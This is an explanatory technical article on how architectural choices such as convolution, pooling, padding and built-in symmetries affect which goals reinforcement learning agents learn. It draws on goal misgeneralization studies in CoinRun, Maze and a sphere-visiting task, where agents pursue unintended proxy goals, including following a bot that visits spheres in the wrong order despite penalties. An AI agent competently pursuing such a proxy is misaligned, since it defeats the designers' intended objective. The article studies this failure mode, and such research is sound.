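# Which invariances learned goals inherit from network architecture

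## Goals defined by place, direction, relative position or object

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a game's screen image, picks an action, and sometimes earns a reward. The policy is the function that turns an observation into a probability for each possible action. Here the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights to make actions that led to more reward more likely. The reward ranks behaviour only in the situations that occur during training, and several quite different goals can produce the same behaviour in those situations but different behaviour when the situation changes.

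Architecture is one possible explanation for why an agent learns one of these goals and not another. It includes everything about a network's layout that the designer fixes before training, such as whether the same small filter is applied across the whole image, as in a convolutional network, or whether a later layer averages over the image. These choices affect how easily the network can respond to an object's position and to its identity. Few experiments directly test whether, as one might expect, a network that represents position well learns to seek places and one that represents it poorly learns to seek objects, because few both vary the architecture and measure the goal.

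### Policies, critics and unintended goals

Most agents in this field have two outputs, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, and it alone picks the actions once training ends. The critic estimates how much reward is still to come, and training strengthens the actions that turned out better than this estimate. The actor and critic often share an encoder, the part of the network that turns an image into features, but they can still learn different goals. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes one such agent, whose actor and critic had learned different unintended goals.

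An agent shows goal misgeneralization when it stays capable in a new situation but pursues something other than the goal that training rewarded. The term comes from *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), which includes an example that distinguishes it from ordinary failure. An agent in a simulated 3D world learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a loss of capability. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that bot despite repeated penalties, which is goal misgeneralization.

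"Pursues" describes behaviour here. Shah and colleagues define an agent's behaviour as consistent with a goal if it amounts to doing that task well. The network need not contain a representation of the goal or a desire for it. Langosco and colleagues calculated whether a path looks goal-directed by comparing two explanations for it, an agent heading for some target and a device following an arbitrary rule. In a small gridworld, their method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy that walked to the goal's old location was an agent, and 0.0674 for a policy that got stuck after its starting point changed. Every target in that calculation was a single square of the grid, so the method can detect that a path has a target but cannot determine whether the policy was pursuing a square, a direction or an object.

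A proxy goal is an unintended goal that earned about as much reward as the intended one during training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a strict version of this idea, in which a training environment is ambiguous between two goals if exactly the same policies are optimal for both. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) applies a one-sided test to each level, which is one generated instance of a game with its own layout and object positions. A level fails to distinguish the proxy from the true goal if every policy optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, so training on it can never teach an agent to drop the proxy.

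Adding a few levels that distinguish the goals may not help. Suppose a policy's total reward on a level always lies between 0 and 1, and one training level in a hundred distinguishes the goals. A policy that follows the proxy everywhere loses at most 1 point on each of those rare levels, so at most 0.01 on average. If training can end with any policy within 0.01 of the best, it may end with this one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved the general form of this result and stated that it concerns only what is possible. The actual outcome also depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training method to reach some solutions sooner than others that fit equally well, and architecture is one source of that bias.

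### Moving the cheese

In a hypothetical example, a mouse is on a board with five columns, five rows and no inner walls. Each cell is labelled (column, row), counting from the bottom left, so the top right cell is (5, 5). The mouse starts each round in a random cell and moves one cell up, down, left or right per step. In training, the cheese is always in (5, 5), and a water bowl, which the mouse can walk across, is always next to it in (4, 5). Reaching the cheese earns one point and ends the round.

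"Go to cell (5, 5)" is a place goal, fixed in absolute coordinates. "Go up and right until the edge stops you" is a direction goal, which specifies an axis or heading but no particular cell. "Go to the cell just right of the bowl" uses a relative frame, which measures position from the agent or another thing in the scene. "Go to the cheese" is an object goal, which depends on what a thing is or looks like, wherever it is. All four rules bring the mouse to the cheese in the fewest possible steps from every starting cell, such as five steps from cell (2, 3), so further training on this board cannot favour one rule through its reward.

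The mouse now starts in (3, 1). The board then changes in three steps, and each change stays in place. First, the cheese moves to (1, 4). Then the bowl moves to (2, 2). Finally, the board grows to seven columns and seven rows, with the new cells added at the top and on the right.

| Rule | Where it leads in training | Cheese moved | Bowl moved too | Board enlarged too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to cell (5, 5) | (5, 5) | (5, 5) | (5, 5) | (5, 5) |
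| Go up and right | (5, 5) | (5, 5) | (5, 5) | (7, 7) |
| Go just right of the bowl | (5, 5) | (5, 5) | (3, 2) | (3, 2) |
| Go to the cheese | (5, 5) | (1, 4) | (1, 4) | (1, 4) |

Moving the cheese shows only whether the mouse learned the object goal. The other three rules all still lead to the same empty corner, so an observer who saw the mouse go there could not tell which of them it had learned. To separate place from direction, the experimenter has to change the space itself. Langosco and colleagues did something similar in CoinRun, a running and jumping game, when they made the wall at the end of the level permeable and the agent kept moving right.

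The starting cell also matters. A mouse that starts in column 3 and only moves up or right cannot reach column 1, so it never finds the moved cheese there by luck. A mouse that starts at (1, 1) might, so a careful test has to subtract these chance successes.

The nearest published counterpart is a game that Abdel Sadek and colleagues call "Cheese in the Corner", which has inner walls and uses the top left corner as the proxy. Object goals can also be divided further, by features such as colour and shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to seek objects that combined one of three colours with one of four shapes. An agent trained on a red cross may then seek red things, crosses, or some mixture of the two.

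### Invariance and equivariance

The four kinds of goal react differently when someone shifts, mirrors or turns the whole scene, with mouse, cheese, bowl and walls all moving together. Two terms describe the possible reactions. Let $T$ be the transformation. A function $f$ is invariant under $T$ if its output stays the same:

$$f(Tx) = f(x)$$

A policy $\pi$ is equivariant if its output changes in step with the scene. With $s$ for the scene and $a$ for an action, that means

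$$\pi(Ta \mid Ts) = \pi(a \mid s)$$

If $T$ swaps left and right, an equivariant policy must step left in the mirrored scene with the same probability as it steps right in the original. Shifts are a special case in which $Ta = a$, because sliding the scene three cells over does not change what "up" or "left" means. A shift-equivariant policy therefore gives the same action probabilities before and after the shift.

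A goal is preserved under a transformation if the same rule, applied to the transformed scene, selects the transformed version of the original target or heading.

| Goal | Shift | Left-right mirroring | Up-down mirroring | Quarter turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell (5, 5) | changes | changes | changes | changes |
| Always go right | survives | changes | survives | changes |
| The cell just right of the bowl | survives | changes | survives | changes |
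| The cheese | survives | survives | survives | survives |

Some entries in the table depend on the particular goal. Both mirrorings in the table change the goal "up and right", but a mirroring across the diagonal that swaps up with right leaves it unchanged. The same is true of the corner cell (5, 5) on the original board. Mirroring or turning that board would not change a place goal at its centre, but any shift would. A relative goal that specifies only a distance, such as "any cell touching the bowl", stays the same under all of these transformations.

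The row for the cheese assumes that the object still counts as the same object after the transformation. Brown and Young's shapes included a diagonal cross and an upright plus, which differ by a rotation of about 45 degrees. A network invariant to all rotations would have difficulty distinguishing them, so an agent built on it could hardly learn to seek one and avoid the other.

Direction goals and axis-based relative goals have identical rows, so a test that only shifts or mirrors the whole scene cannot distinguish them, and the experimenter has to move only the landmark.

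### Procgen and its cameras

Much of the evidence comes from Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games that OpenAI released in December 2019. Each level is randomly generated, with its own layout, textures and positions. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) gave all the games the same interface, in which the agent sees a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels and chooses among 15 actions, some of which do nothing in some games. They test generalization by training an agent on a fixed set of 500 levels in the hard setting or 200 in the easy one, then scoring it on levels drawn from the generator's full range. According to OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), agents needed 500 to 1,000 training levels before they could handle new ones, and in some games as many as 10,000 before they did as well on new levels as on the training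 levels.

That standard test measures capability and may not show which goal a policy has learned. In CoinRun, the player starts at the far left and the coin lies at the far right in both training and unseen levels, so a policy that ignores the coin can score well on both. In the standard version of Maze, a mouse looks for cheese placed at random. Langosco and colleagues therefore had to change both games. They kept the cheese in the upper right corner during training in Maze and scattered the coins during testing in CoinRun.

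The games also differ in how the camera moves, which changes what a network can infer from the image. *Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues, 2025) tabulates the camera movement for all 16 games. In CoinRun, CaveFlyer, Jumper and Ninja, the camera follows the agent horizontally and vertically, so the agent always appears at the same spot on the screen. In Climber, FruitBot and Plunder, the agent's position on the screen varies only horizontally. In the other nine games, the agent moves about the screen in both directions, although BossFight limits the vertical movement. These nine include Maze and Heist (a maze with keys and coloured locks), where the map stays still.

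Write $x$ for a position in the level and $p$ for a position in the image. With a camera that follows the agent,

$$p_{\text{thing}} = c + (x_{\text{thing}} - x_{\text{agent}})$$

where $c$ is the constant spot at which the agent appears. With a fixed camera, and leaving scale aside, $p_{\text{thing}} = x_{\text{thing}}$. "Absolute position in the image" thus means distance and direction from the agent in CoinRun, and location on the map in Maze. Suppose a network has a separate weight for every part of the image. In CoinRun those weights give it a relative frame for free. In Maze they give it map coordinates, and it has to work out relative positions by comparing where the mouse is with where the cheese is.

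The camera alone can rule out a goal. In CoinRun, the coin's position in the image doesn't show how far along the level it is. A policy without memory can head right, or head for an end wall once one comes into view, but it can't locate "the cell 60 columns from the start". In Maze, the mazes range from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 cells, and solid wall pads the smaller ones to full size. The top right corner of the maze therefore falls on different pixels in different levels, so "go to the top right corner" is partly a relative goal, measured from the maze's own walls.

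Sensitivity to position can be useful, as in the game Heist. The top right corner of the screen displays the keys that the player already holds, so an agent can tell directly from a key's position that it is not worth chasing.

A researcher can change the camera without changing the network, because the camera is part of the input. The code of *Procgen Benchmark* has a setting that either centres the view on the agent or shows the full level, and the memory versions of Maze and Heist show only a small patch around the agent. If the camera is not controlled, a difference between CoinRun and Maze agents could come from the camera, the task or the network.

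### Three ways an architecture can bear on a goal

An architecture may make a goal impossible to express. Suppose a policy is exactly invariant under shifts and the board is so large that no edge is in view. To reach column 5, a mouse in column 3 must go right and a mouse in column 6 must go left. The second scene is a shifted copy of the first, so the policy must give both the same action probabilities, and no setting of its weights will make it pursue that column. If an edge is in view, the policy can measure from it, and a goal that looks like a fixed place is then defined by distance from the edge. Such impossibility claims are mathematical, so a single trained network that is a counterexample is enough to refute one.

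More often, an architecture makes a goal easier or harder to learn. The final stage of a convolutional encoder is an example. Each of its channels produces a feature map, a grid of values laid out like the image. Flattening preserves absolute position because it passes every cell of every map to the next layer with its own weight. Global average pooling replaces each map with its mean, which discards most of that information. Some remains because, as Trumpp and colleagues note, convolutional layers can pick up absolute position from the image borders and the zeros that pad them before any averaging. Pooling therefore lowers a policy's translation sensitivity, the amount by which its action probabilities change when the scene shifts, but not to zero. Establishing such a tendency requires evidence from many training runs, with networks that differ in only one component.

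The architecture may also not determine which rule the agent learns. A flattening network has access both to where things are and to what they look like, so it can in principle express all four rules for the mouse. Shah and colleagues describe how two settings of the same network's weights can fit the training data equally well but behave differently on new data, and how the random starting weights can help decide which one training reaches. Langosco and colleagues add that an agent may learn a proxy because it brings more frequent rewards along the way. Brown and Young found that a goal from an early stage of training could persist after a later stage had rewarded a different one. An agent can also follow more than one rule. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one trained network that goes to the cheese in some mazes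 and to the old corner in others.

Langosco and colleagues, Abdel Sadek and colleagues, and Brown and Young measured goals, but their main comparisons varied the levels, the training method or the sequence of tasks rather than the type of network. Trumpp and colleagues varied the network and found the largest gains from pooling in games where the camera does not follow the agent. But they measured scores and translation sensitivity rather than goals, and a higher score in a game whose goal never changes is compatible with more than one of the mouse's rules.

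## Theory: what a built-in symmetry forbids a policy to pursue

The limit that kept the mouse from pursuing column 5 applies to any unmarked cell, and other symmetries impose similar limits. The arguments about shifts and mirrors are deductions from the definitions of invariance and equivariance, so they don't depend on any trained agent. They also show that an exact symmetry guarantees little, because it often allows a rule very similar to one it excludes.

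### Shifting the whole scene

Put the mouse on a board so large that no edge is in view. Let $T_v$ shift the whole scene, mouse and objects together, by $v$ cells. Suppose that the policy is exactly shift-invariant and that moves work the same way everywhere on the board:

$$\pi(a \mid T_v s) = \pi(a \mid s), \qquad P(T_v s' \mid T_v s, a) = P(s' \mid s, a)$$

Here $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ turns scene $s$ into scene $s'$. The probability of a whole path is a product over its steps:

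$$\Pr(s_1, \dots, s_n \mid s_0) = \prod_{t=0}^{n-1} \sum_a \pi(a \mid s_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a)$$

Shifting every scene changes none of the factors, so the shifted path from the shifted start has the same probability as the original path from the original start. If the mouse always ends at cell $q$ in the original scene, it always ends at $q + v$ in the shifted one, so it cannot be aiming at $q$ in both.

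Random choices do not remove this limit. The probability of ending at $q$ from a scene shifted by $v$ equals the probability of ending at $q - v$ from the original scene. With $k$ different shifts, these are the probabilities of $k$ different final cells from one starting scene, so they add up to at most 1. Averaged over $k$ shifted copies of a scene, the mouse therefore ends at any given cell at most $1/k$ of the time, which is 10% for ten copies. Memory does not help either if it starts blank and its updates are also shift-invariant. The mouse could count ten cells from where it began, but the cell it reaches would shift with its starting position.

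Choosing the shift that carries the mouse to the origin shows which rules remain. With $m$, $c$ and $b$ for the positions of mouse, cheese and bowl,

$$\pi(a \mid m, c, b) = \pi(a \mid 0,\; c - m,\; b - m)$$

An exactly shift-invariant policy thus depends only on the positions of things relative to the agent. If the board is empty apart from the mouse, there are no relative positions to use, so a policy without memory must have the same action probabilities everywhere. The mouse can drift in one direction or wander, but it cannot steer towards a particular location.

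The result does not hold if something visible marks the cell, such as a corner of the maze, because the marker shifts with the rest of the scene. If the cheese is always in the top right corner, shift invariance would therefore not stop a mouse from learning to go there.

Image borders also limit translation symmetry. A picture that shifts to the right loses a strip on its right side and needs new pixels on its left, so the shift is exact only if nothing relevant crosses the border or if the picture wraps around. A display fixed to the screen, like the key display in Heist, does not move with the maze, so a policy can measure positions relative to it. Border padding in real convolutional layers also breaks the symmetry.

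The argument covers only shifts of the whole scene. Moving the cheese but not the bowl produces a different scene, and shift invariance does not constrain what the policy does there.

### Mirroring the whole scene

The policy "always move right" has $\pi(\text{right} \mid s) = 1$ in every scene, shifted or not, so shift invariance cannot prevent an agent from learning this proxy. The proxy fits the behaviour of the CoinRun agent that kept moving right through the end wall.

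Mirror equivariance excludes the policy "always move right". It requires $\pi(\text{left} \mid Ms) = \pi(\text{right} \mid s)$, where $M$ mirrors the state $s$, but under this policy the left-hand side is 0 and the right-hand side is 1.

Now suppose that the agent starts every training level beside a wall on the left, with the coin at the far right. The rule "move away from the starting wall" is equivariant, because it means going right in these levels and left in their mirror images. During training it chooses the same actions as "always move right" and so earns the same reward. If the coin later lies off the agent's path, both rules lead past it. Adding mirrored levels to training would not help, because the coin would still be at the opposite end from the wall. The designer has to change where the coin lies relative to the wall.

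This substitute needs a visible cue, because the equation forces equal probabilities for left and right when a view is its own mirror image ($Ms = s$). If the camera follows the agent, the starting wall soon leaves the view. The policy would then need another cue, such as the direction the character faces, or a memory of the start.

The same construction works for any symmetry. Take a rule $\rho$ that earns full reward in training, and suppose that no training scene is a transformed copy of itself or of another training scene. For each training scene $s$ and each transformation $g$, define

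$$\rho'(gs) = g\rho(s)$$

The new rule is equivariant and matches the old one on every training scene. A perfectly flexible network with the built-in symmetry can therefore still learn the proxy's training behaviour. The symmetry affects only how that behaviour extends to transformed scenes. For example, "always move right" becomes "move away from the wall", and "go to this cell" becomes "go to the cell in this position relative to everything else".

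### Symmetries of a decision problem

Researchers mostly build symmetry into agents so that they need less experience. Van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues (2020), in *MDP Homomorphic Networks*, start from the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard description of a task by its states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities. A symmetry of an MDP is a pair of maps, $L_g$ on states and $K_g$ on actions, that together preserve rewards and transitions:

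$$R(s, a) = R(L_g[s], K_g[a]), \qquad P(s' \mid s, a) = P(L_g[s'] \mid L_g[s], K_g[a])$$

In CartPole, for example, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The best response to a pole falling left is the mirror image of the best response to one falling right. An MDP homomorphism merges such equivalent state-action pairs, which makes the problem smaller. An optimal policy for the smaller problem carries over to the original, and the resulting policy is equivariant, which here means that mirroring the state mirrors the action.

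To build a layer with this property, van der Pol and colleagues average a weight matrix $W$ over the group $G$ of transformations:

$$S(W) = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} K_g^{-1} W L_g$$

A layer with two inputs, "cheese on the left" and "cheese on the right", and two outputs, the scores for going left and right, shows the effect. For mirroring, both $K_g$ and $L_g$ swap the two entries, and the average is

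$$S\begin{pmatrix} p & q \\ r & t \end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} p + t & q + r \\ q + r & p + t \end{pmatrix}$$

The averaging reduces four free weights to two, one for moving towards the cheese and one for moving away from it. It also makes the constant terms added to the two scores equal, so the layer cannot favour the right when its input is zero.

Van der Pol and colleagues tested equivariant networks on CartPole, the video game Pong and a small predator-prey game, with 15 to 25 random seeds per task. The equivariant networks learned faster than ordinary ones in all three, although the advantage was much smaller in an additional test on Breakout. In the predator-prey game, the input and the network together limit which goals the agent can pursue. The game uses a 7 by 7 grid whose opposite edges join, and the agent sees only the prey's position relative to itself, which rules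 out goals tied to a particular place. Equivariance under quarter turns rules out any fixed heading, leaving only goals defined by where the prey is. The researchers measured how quickly reward rose and did not test for proxy goals.

Wang, Walters and Platt (2022), in *SO(2)-Equivariant Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to rotations in simulated robot manipulation. They proved that if rewards and transitions are invariant under a group, the optimal policy satisfies $\pi^*(gs) = g\pi^*(s)$ for every $g$ in the group. The proof uses $Q^*(s, a)$, the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. Substituting $gs$ and $ga$ into the equation that defines $Q^*$ yields the same equation, because $g$ leaves rewards and transitions unchanged. The equation has only one solution, so $Q^*(gs, ga) = Q^*(s, a)$. Therefore, when the scene is rotated,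 the best action rotates with it.

One of their experiments resembles a test for direction goals. They trained agents on tasks such as opening a drawer, with the objects always at one orientation, and then tested them at random orientations. In training, pulling in a fixed direction and pulling the drawer outwards were the same action. Over four runs, only the equivariant agent coped with the new orientations, which it could not have done by pulling in a fixed direction. The ordinary networks' failure is harder to interpret, since they may have learned the fixed direction or may have lost their competence on unfamiliar images.

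### Transforming the goal together with the state

The proof requires an invariant reward. A reward for reaching a particular unmarked cell isn't invariant, because the rewarded cell stays in place when the mouse is shifted. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to it.

The situation changes when the agent receives its goal as an input. On the board with five columns, a mouse at (2, 3) that must reach (5, 3) should go right. Mirroring moves the mouse to (4, 3) and the goal to (1, 3), and the mouse should now go left, as equivariance requires. If only the mouse moves, the goal stays at (5, 3) and the right action is still "right", yet an equivariance rule that ignored the goal would demand "left". Tangri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning*, stated the correct condition, with $z$ for the goal:

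$$\pi^*(gs, gz) = g\pi^*(s, z)$$

The proof combines the state and the goal into one larger state and applies the 2022 theorem. A network of this kind can pursue any fixed cell, as long as it receives the cell's coordinates as an input that transforms with the scene.

Zhang, Fang and Lan (2026), in *Structuring Value Representations via Geometric Coherence in Markov Decision Processes*, note that training on transformed images without relabelling the actions risks teaching invariance where the task needs equivariance. Leaving the actions unchanged is harmless when the images are only shifted.

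Tangri and colleagues' agent learns one encoding for a state and action and another for a goal, and it scores an action by how similar the two are. Each encoding consists of blocks of eight numbers, one for each of eight rotations. When the input rotates, the numbers within each block shift cyclically. The two encodings therefore still line up when state, action and goal all rotate together, so the score stays the same, but it can change, as it should, when only the goal rotates.

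A comparison version collapsed each block to a single number before computing the similarity. This makes each encoding invariant on its own, so the score cannot depend on whether the goal is north or east of the robot's gripper. When both versions used ordinary actors, the collapsed one learned far less efficiently.

The full agent beat its non-equivariant counterpart in most of the simulated tasks, with three or four seeds each. When the agents learned from fixed datasets, the gap was largest where data were scarce. On a reaching task, the full agent succeeded 90% of the time with five demonstrations and its counterpart 57%; with ten, the rates were 97% and 90%. On a pushing task, they were 60% and 45% with ten demonstrations, and 73% and 68% with fifty. Policies trained with the equivariant method generated the demonstrations, which may have favoured it. A non-equivariant agent did best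 in one task of moving objects between bins, and Tangri and colleagues suggest that the goal positions varied too little for the symmetry to help. These experiments varied the architecture, but they measured how well agents reach a goal they are given, which is a different problem from inferring a goal from reward.

### When the symmetry makes the intended goal unlearnable

A built-in symmetry can also exclude the goal the designer wants. Wang, Park and colleagues (2022) distinguished three cases in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry*. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) refined these cases to apply input by input in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*. Let $f$ be the correct response, $x$ an input that occurs and $g$ a transformation.

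| Case | Does $gx$ occur? | Correct response to $gx$ |
|---|---|---|
| Correct equivariance | yes | $f(gx) = gf(x)$ |
| Incorrect equivariance | yes | $f(gx) \neq gf(x)$ |
| Extrinsic equivariance | no | the data leave it open |

Wang, Zhu and colleagues trained a simulated robot to imitate demonstrations of two tasks. In stacking, it had to put a green triangle on a blue cube, and mirroring the scene mirrors the right action. In sorting, it had to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right. A mirrored sorting scene still requires red to go left, but a mirror-equivariant policy that pushes red left in one scene must push it right in the other. It can be correct in at most one of the two. If a share $c$ of the tasks is stacking and the rest is sorting, its success rate cannot exceed

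$$0.5 + 0.5c$$

Measured performance closely followed this bound, while an ordinary convolutional network did about equally well for every mixture. With sorting alone, the equivariant policy cannot do better than chance, however much it trains, because the intended goal is a direction goal.

They then coloured the two sides of the workspace grey, using five shades only on the left and five others only on the right. Mirrored scenes now never occurred in the data, so the symmetry was extrinsic and the policy could in principle learn "push red to the side with these shades". The goal was still hard to learn, and the policy succeeded 71.5% of the time, against 99.5% for the ordinary network.

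An extrinsic symmetry can also help. Wang, Park and colleagues had networks estimate how far a group of toy ducks had turned between two pictures. When the pictures were distorted, for example by a slanted camera, rotating the image no longer matched rotating the ducks, and rotated images fell outside the data. The equivariant network still did better than an ordinary one of similar size, especially with little data. When the researchers changed the labels to contradict the symmetry, the equivariant network's accuracy could not exceed 62.5%, and the ordinary network did better.

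Training levels that don't distinguish a proxy goal from the intended one often belong to the extrinsic case. If the coin is always to the right of the start, for example, training never includes the mirror image of any level. No error bound applies, and the reward gives no information about mirrored levels, so the policy's behaviour on them depends on its architecture and on whichever rule it happened to learn.

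### Exactly equivariant world models

*Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (Wang, 2026) studies world models, which are networks that predict what will happen after an action. An agent can plan by trying out actions in the model first. Wang proved that if the dynamics and the model are both exactly equivariant, and rotations preserve lengths in the model's internal representation, the relative prediction error is the same at every orientation. Rotating a test case rotates the prediction and the true outcome together, so the distance between them does not change.

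In the experiments, models trained on a limited range of orientations were tested on rotated data. The PushT task is to push a T-shaped block. The DROID data are 1,240 recorded steps from real robot arms, and Wang rotated these recordings mathematically. The plain networks had 4.5 to 7.4 times as many weights as the equivariant ones.

| Data | How the new orientations enter | Error relative to familiar orientations, equivariant | Same, plain network |
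|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | worst case | 1.00 | 12.7 |
| Simulated 3D point clouds | worst case | 1.00 | 17.2 |
| DROID | average over random 3D rotations | 1.00 | 11.4 |

A ratio of 1 means the error is uniform, but it can still be large. On the point clouds, the equivariant model's error ranged from about 0.23 to 0.43 across tests, where predicting no change scores 1. Training the plain network on rotated copies of the data lowered its ratio to between 1.06 and 1.46.

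Wang also used the models to control the block in 48 PushT tasks, rotating the starting state and the goal together. With a planner that respected the symmetry, rotation did not change the equivariant model's final angle error, while the plain model's error grew by 3.7 degrees on average. The original planner limited actions to a square range, which most rotations do not map onto itself. With that planner, the equivariant model's error changed by up to 34 degrees on individual tasks, although the average change was indistinguishable from zero. A symmetric network therefore does not guarantee symmetric behaviour if another part of the agent that helps choose actions breaks the symmetry.

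### Partly broken symmetries

In most environments a symmetry holds in some places and fails in others. *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) presents a grid world in which the agent receives only its own coordinates and the goal's. Fixed obstacles block some cells but do not appear in this input. Rotating the agent and goal together leaves the obstacles in place, so a move that was free may now be blocked.

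Such local failures can distort value estimates everywhere. Let $Q_N^*$ be the optimal values in the true environment and $Q_E^*$ those in a version averaged over all rotations. If one step of the value calculation differs between the two by at most $\delta$, Chang and colleagues show that

$$\|Q_N^* - Q_E^*\|_\infty \le \frac{\delta}{1 - \gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the weight that a reward loses with each step of delay. For $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound allows a one-step error to grow a hundredfold. As the number of obstacles rose, the strictly equivariant agent got worse much faster than an ordinary one.

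To remedy this, they train two predictors of the next state, one equivariant and one unconstrained. Where the two disagree by an unusually large amount, a learned gate switches the agent from its equivariant network to an unconstrained one. This agent did best at every number of obstacles, over five seeds. When a simulated robot arm had to reach a given position and orientation, the strictly equivariant agent became unstable or collapsed, while the gated agent kept learning. In a swimming task with almost perfect symmetry, the strictly equivariant agent did slightly better than the gated one.

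The gate has a drawback for goals, since the unconstrained network can express the place and direction goals that the symmetry excluded. It also responds only to conflicts that appear in the data. If mirrored levels never occur in training, both predictors can fit everything the agent has seen, and their disagreement does not indicate that the symmetry would fail in a mirrored level.

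## Theory and probing: how convolutional networks keep track of position

The limits on shift-invariant policies apply only to networks that are exactly shift-invariant, and ordinary convolutional networks are not. A single convolution treats every position the same way if the image has no edges. In practice, position information enters through the treatment of edges, layers that skip cells, flattening and, in some designs, explicit coordinates. Most experiments on these effects compared image classifiers with different architectures and measured position information or accuracy, not an agent's goal.

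### An ideal convolution

A convolutional layer computes each output from a small neighbourhood of its input and uses the same weights everywhere. In one dimension, with an input $x$ and a filter $f$ of width $2k+1$, the output at cell $t$ is

$$y[t] = \sum_{j=-k}^{k} f[j]\, x[t-j]$$

If the input shifts by $v$ cells, the new input is $x'[t] = x[t-v]$, and the new output is

$$y'[t] = \sum_{j=-k}^{k} f[j]\, x[t-v-j] = y[t-v]$$

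The output shifts by the same $v$ cells, so the layer is shift-equivariant. Networks usually replace negative values with zero between layers. This happens at each cell separately, so a stack of such layers is also equivariant. Averaging the final output over all cells gives a shift-invariant result, because an average does not depend on the order of its terms.

The proof assumes that $x[t-j]$ exists for every cell. *Symmetry-preserving neural networks in lattice field theories* (2025) meets this condition by joining opposite edges of the grid, which suits the physical models it studies. A game screen has real edges, so the network needs a rule for what values to use beyond them.

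### Zero padding

The usual rule is zero padding, which surrounds the input with zeros so that the output is the same size as the input. For example, suppose five cells each contain 1, and a filter of three ones adds each cell to its two neighbours. The first cell becomes 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, and the second becomes 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
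| Input | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After one layer | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| After two layers | 5 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 5 |

The input is the same everywhere, but after two layers each cell's value identifies its distance from the nearest edge. Cells equally far from the left and right edges still have the same value because the filter is symmetric. A filter that adds each cell only to its left neighbour gives 1, 2, 2, 2, 2 after one layer and 1, 5, 11, 15, 16 after four, so every cell ends up with a different value.

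*Don't Think It Twice* (2024) describes a similar test on the architecture of a working network for signals over time. The input was a constant 1, and the filters computed moving averages. After the fifth layer, the padding had altered more than half of the values. Zero padding can also unmistakably mark an edge. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024), which is about image generators, points out that an exact zero almost never occurs inside a noisy image, so a patch that contains padding must come from the border.

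Other padding rules fill the gap with copies of existing cells. Circular padding takes them from the opposite edge, reflect padding mirrors the cells near the edge, and replicate padding repeats the outermost cell. All three turn the five ones into 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, which gives no information about position. *An Investigation on The Position Encoding in Vision-Based Dynamics Prediction* (2024) reports the same pattern in networks that predict how objects will move. Only zero padding allowed good predictions when the image was constant, but every padding type did when the image was a fixed set of random values, because the different values acted as landmarks. If a game has the same background in every level, a network could use that background to work out position in the same way, with any type of padding.

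Padding also affects the response to an object. Suppose the row contains a single 1 and four zeros. If the 1 is in the middle, the three-ones filter gives three responses of 1, and the average over the five cells is 0.6. If the 1 is at an edge, one of those responses falls outside the output and the average drops to 0.4, so the average contains information about position.

Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, showed that a network can use this effect to classify images by the position of a patch. They placed identical patches in the top left corner of some images and the bottom right corner of others. A network with one zero-padded layer, a single 5 by 5 filter and global max pooling, which keeps only the largest value of each feature map, told the two apart perfectly. The filter can do this by responding off-centre, so that its response to a patch in one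 corner falls outside the image.

The problem remains without padding, because a filter of width three covers the outermost cell only once and an inner cell three times. Kayhan and van Gemert recommend full convolution, which adds enough zeros for every filter weight to reach every input cell. In the example, the output grows to seven cells and a single 1 always produces three responses. This works on a black background, whose value is zero, but five ones would become 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, which makes the edges even easier to detect.

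### Strides and subsampling

Many networks shrink their feature maps by using a stride of 2, which keeps only every second value. *Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example with the input 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. Taking the larger value of each neighbouring pair and keeping every second result gives 1, 3, 5. If the input shifts by one cell to start at 1, the output is 2, 4, 6, which is not a shifted copy of the first output. A shift of two cells gives 3, 5, 7, which is the first output shifted by one cell. A layer with stride $s$ is therefore equivariant only to shifts by multiples of $s$, and three layers with stride 2 are equivariant only to shifts by multiples of 8.

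Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, found this periodic pattern in simple handwritten-digit classifiers that ended in global average pooling. Accuracy peaked when the shift was a multiple of the pooling window's width and fell in between. Strides reveal an object's position within a cell of a repeating grid but not which cell it is in, so an agent could not find the top right corner from that information alone.

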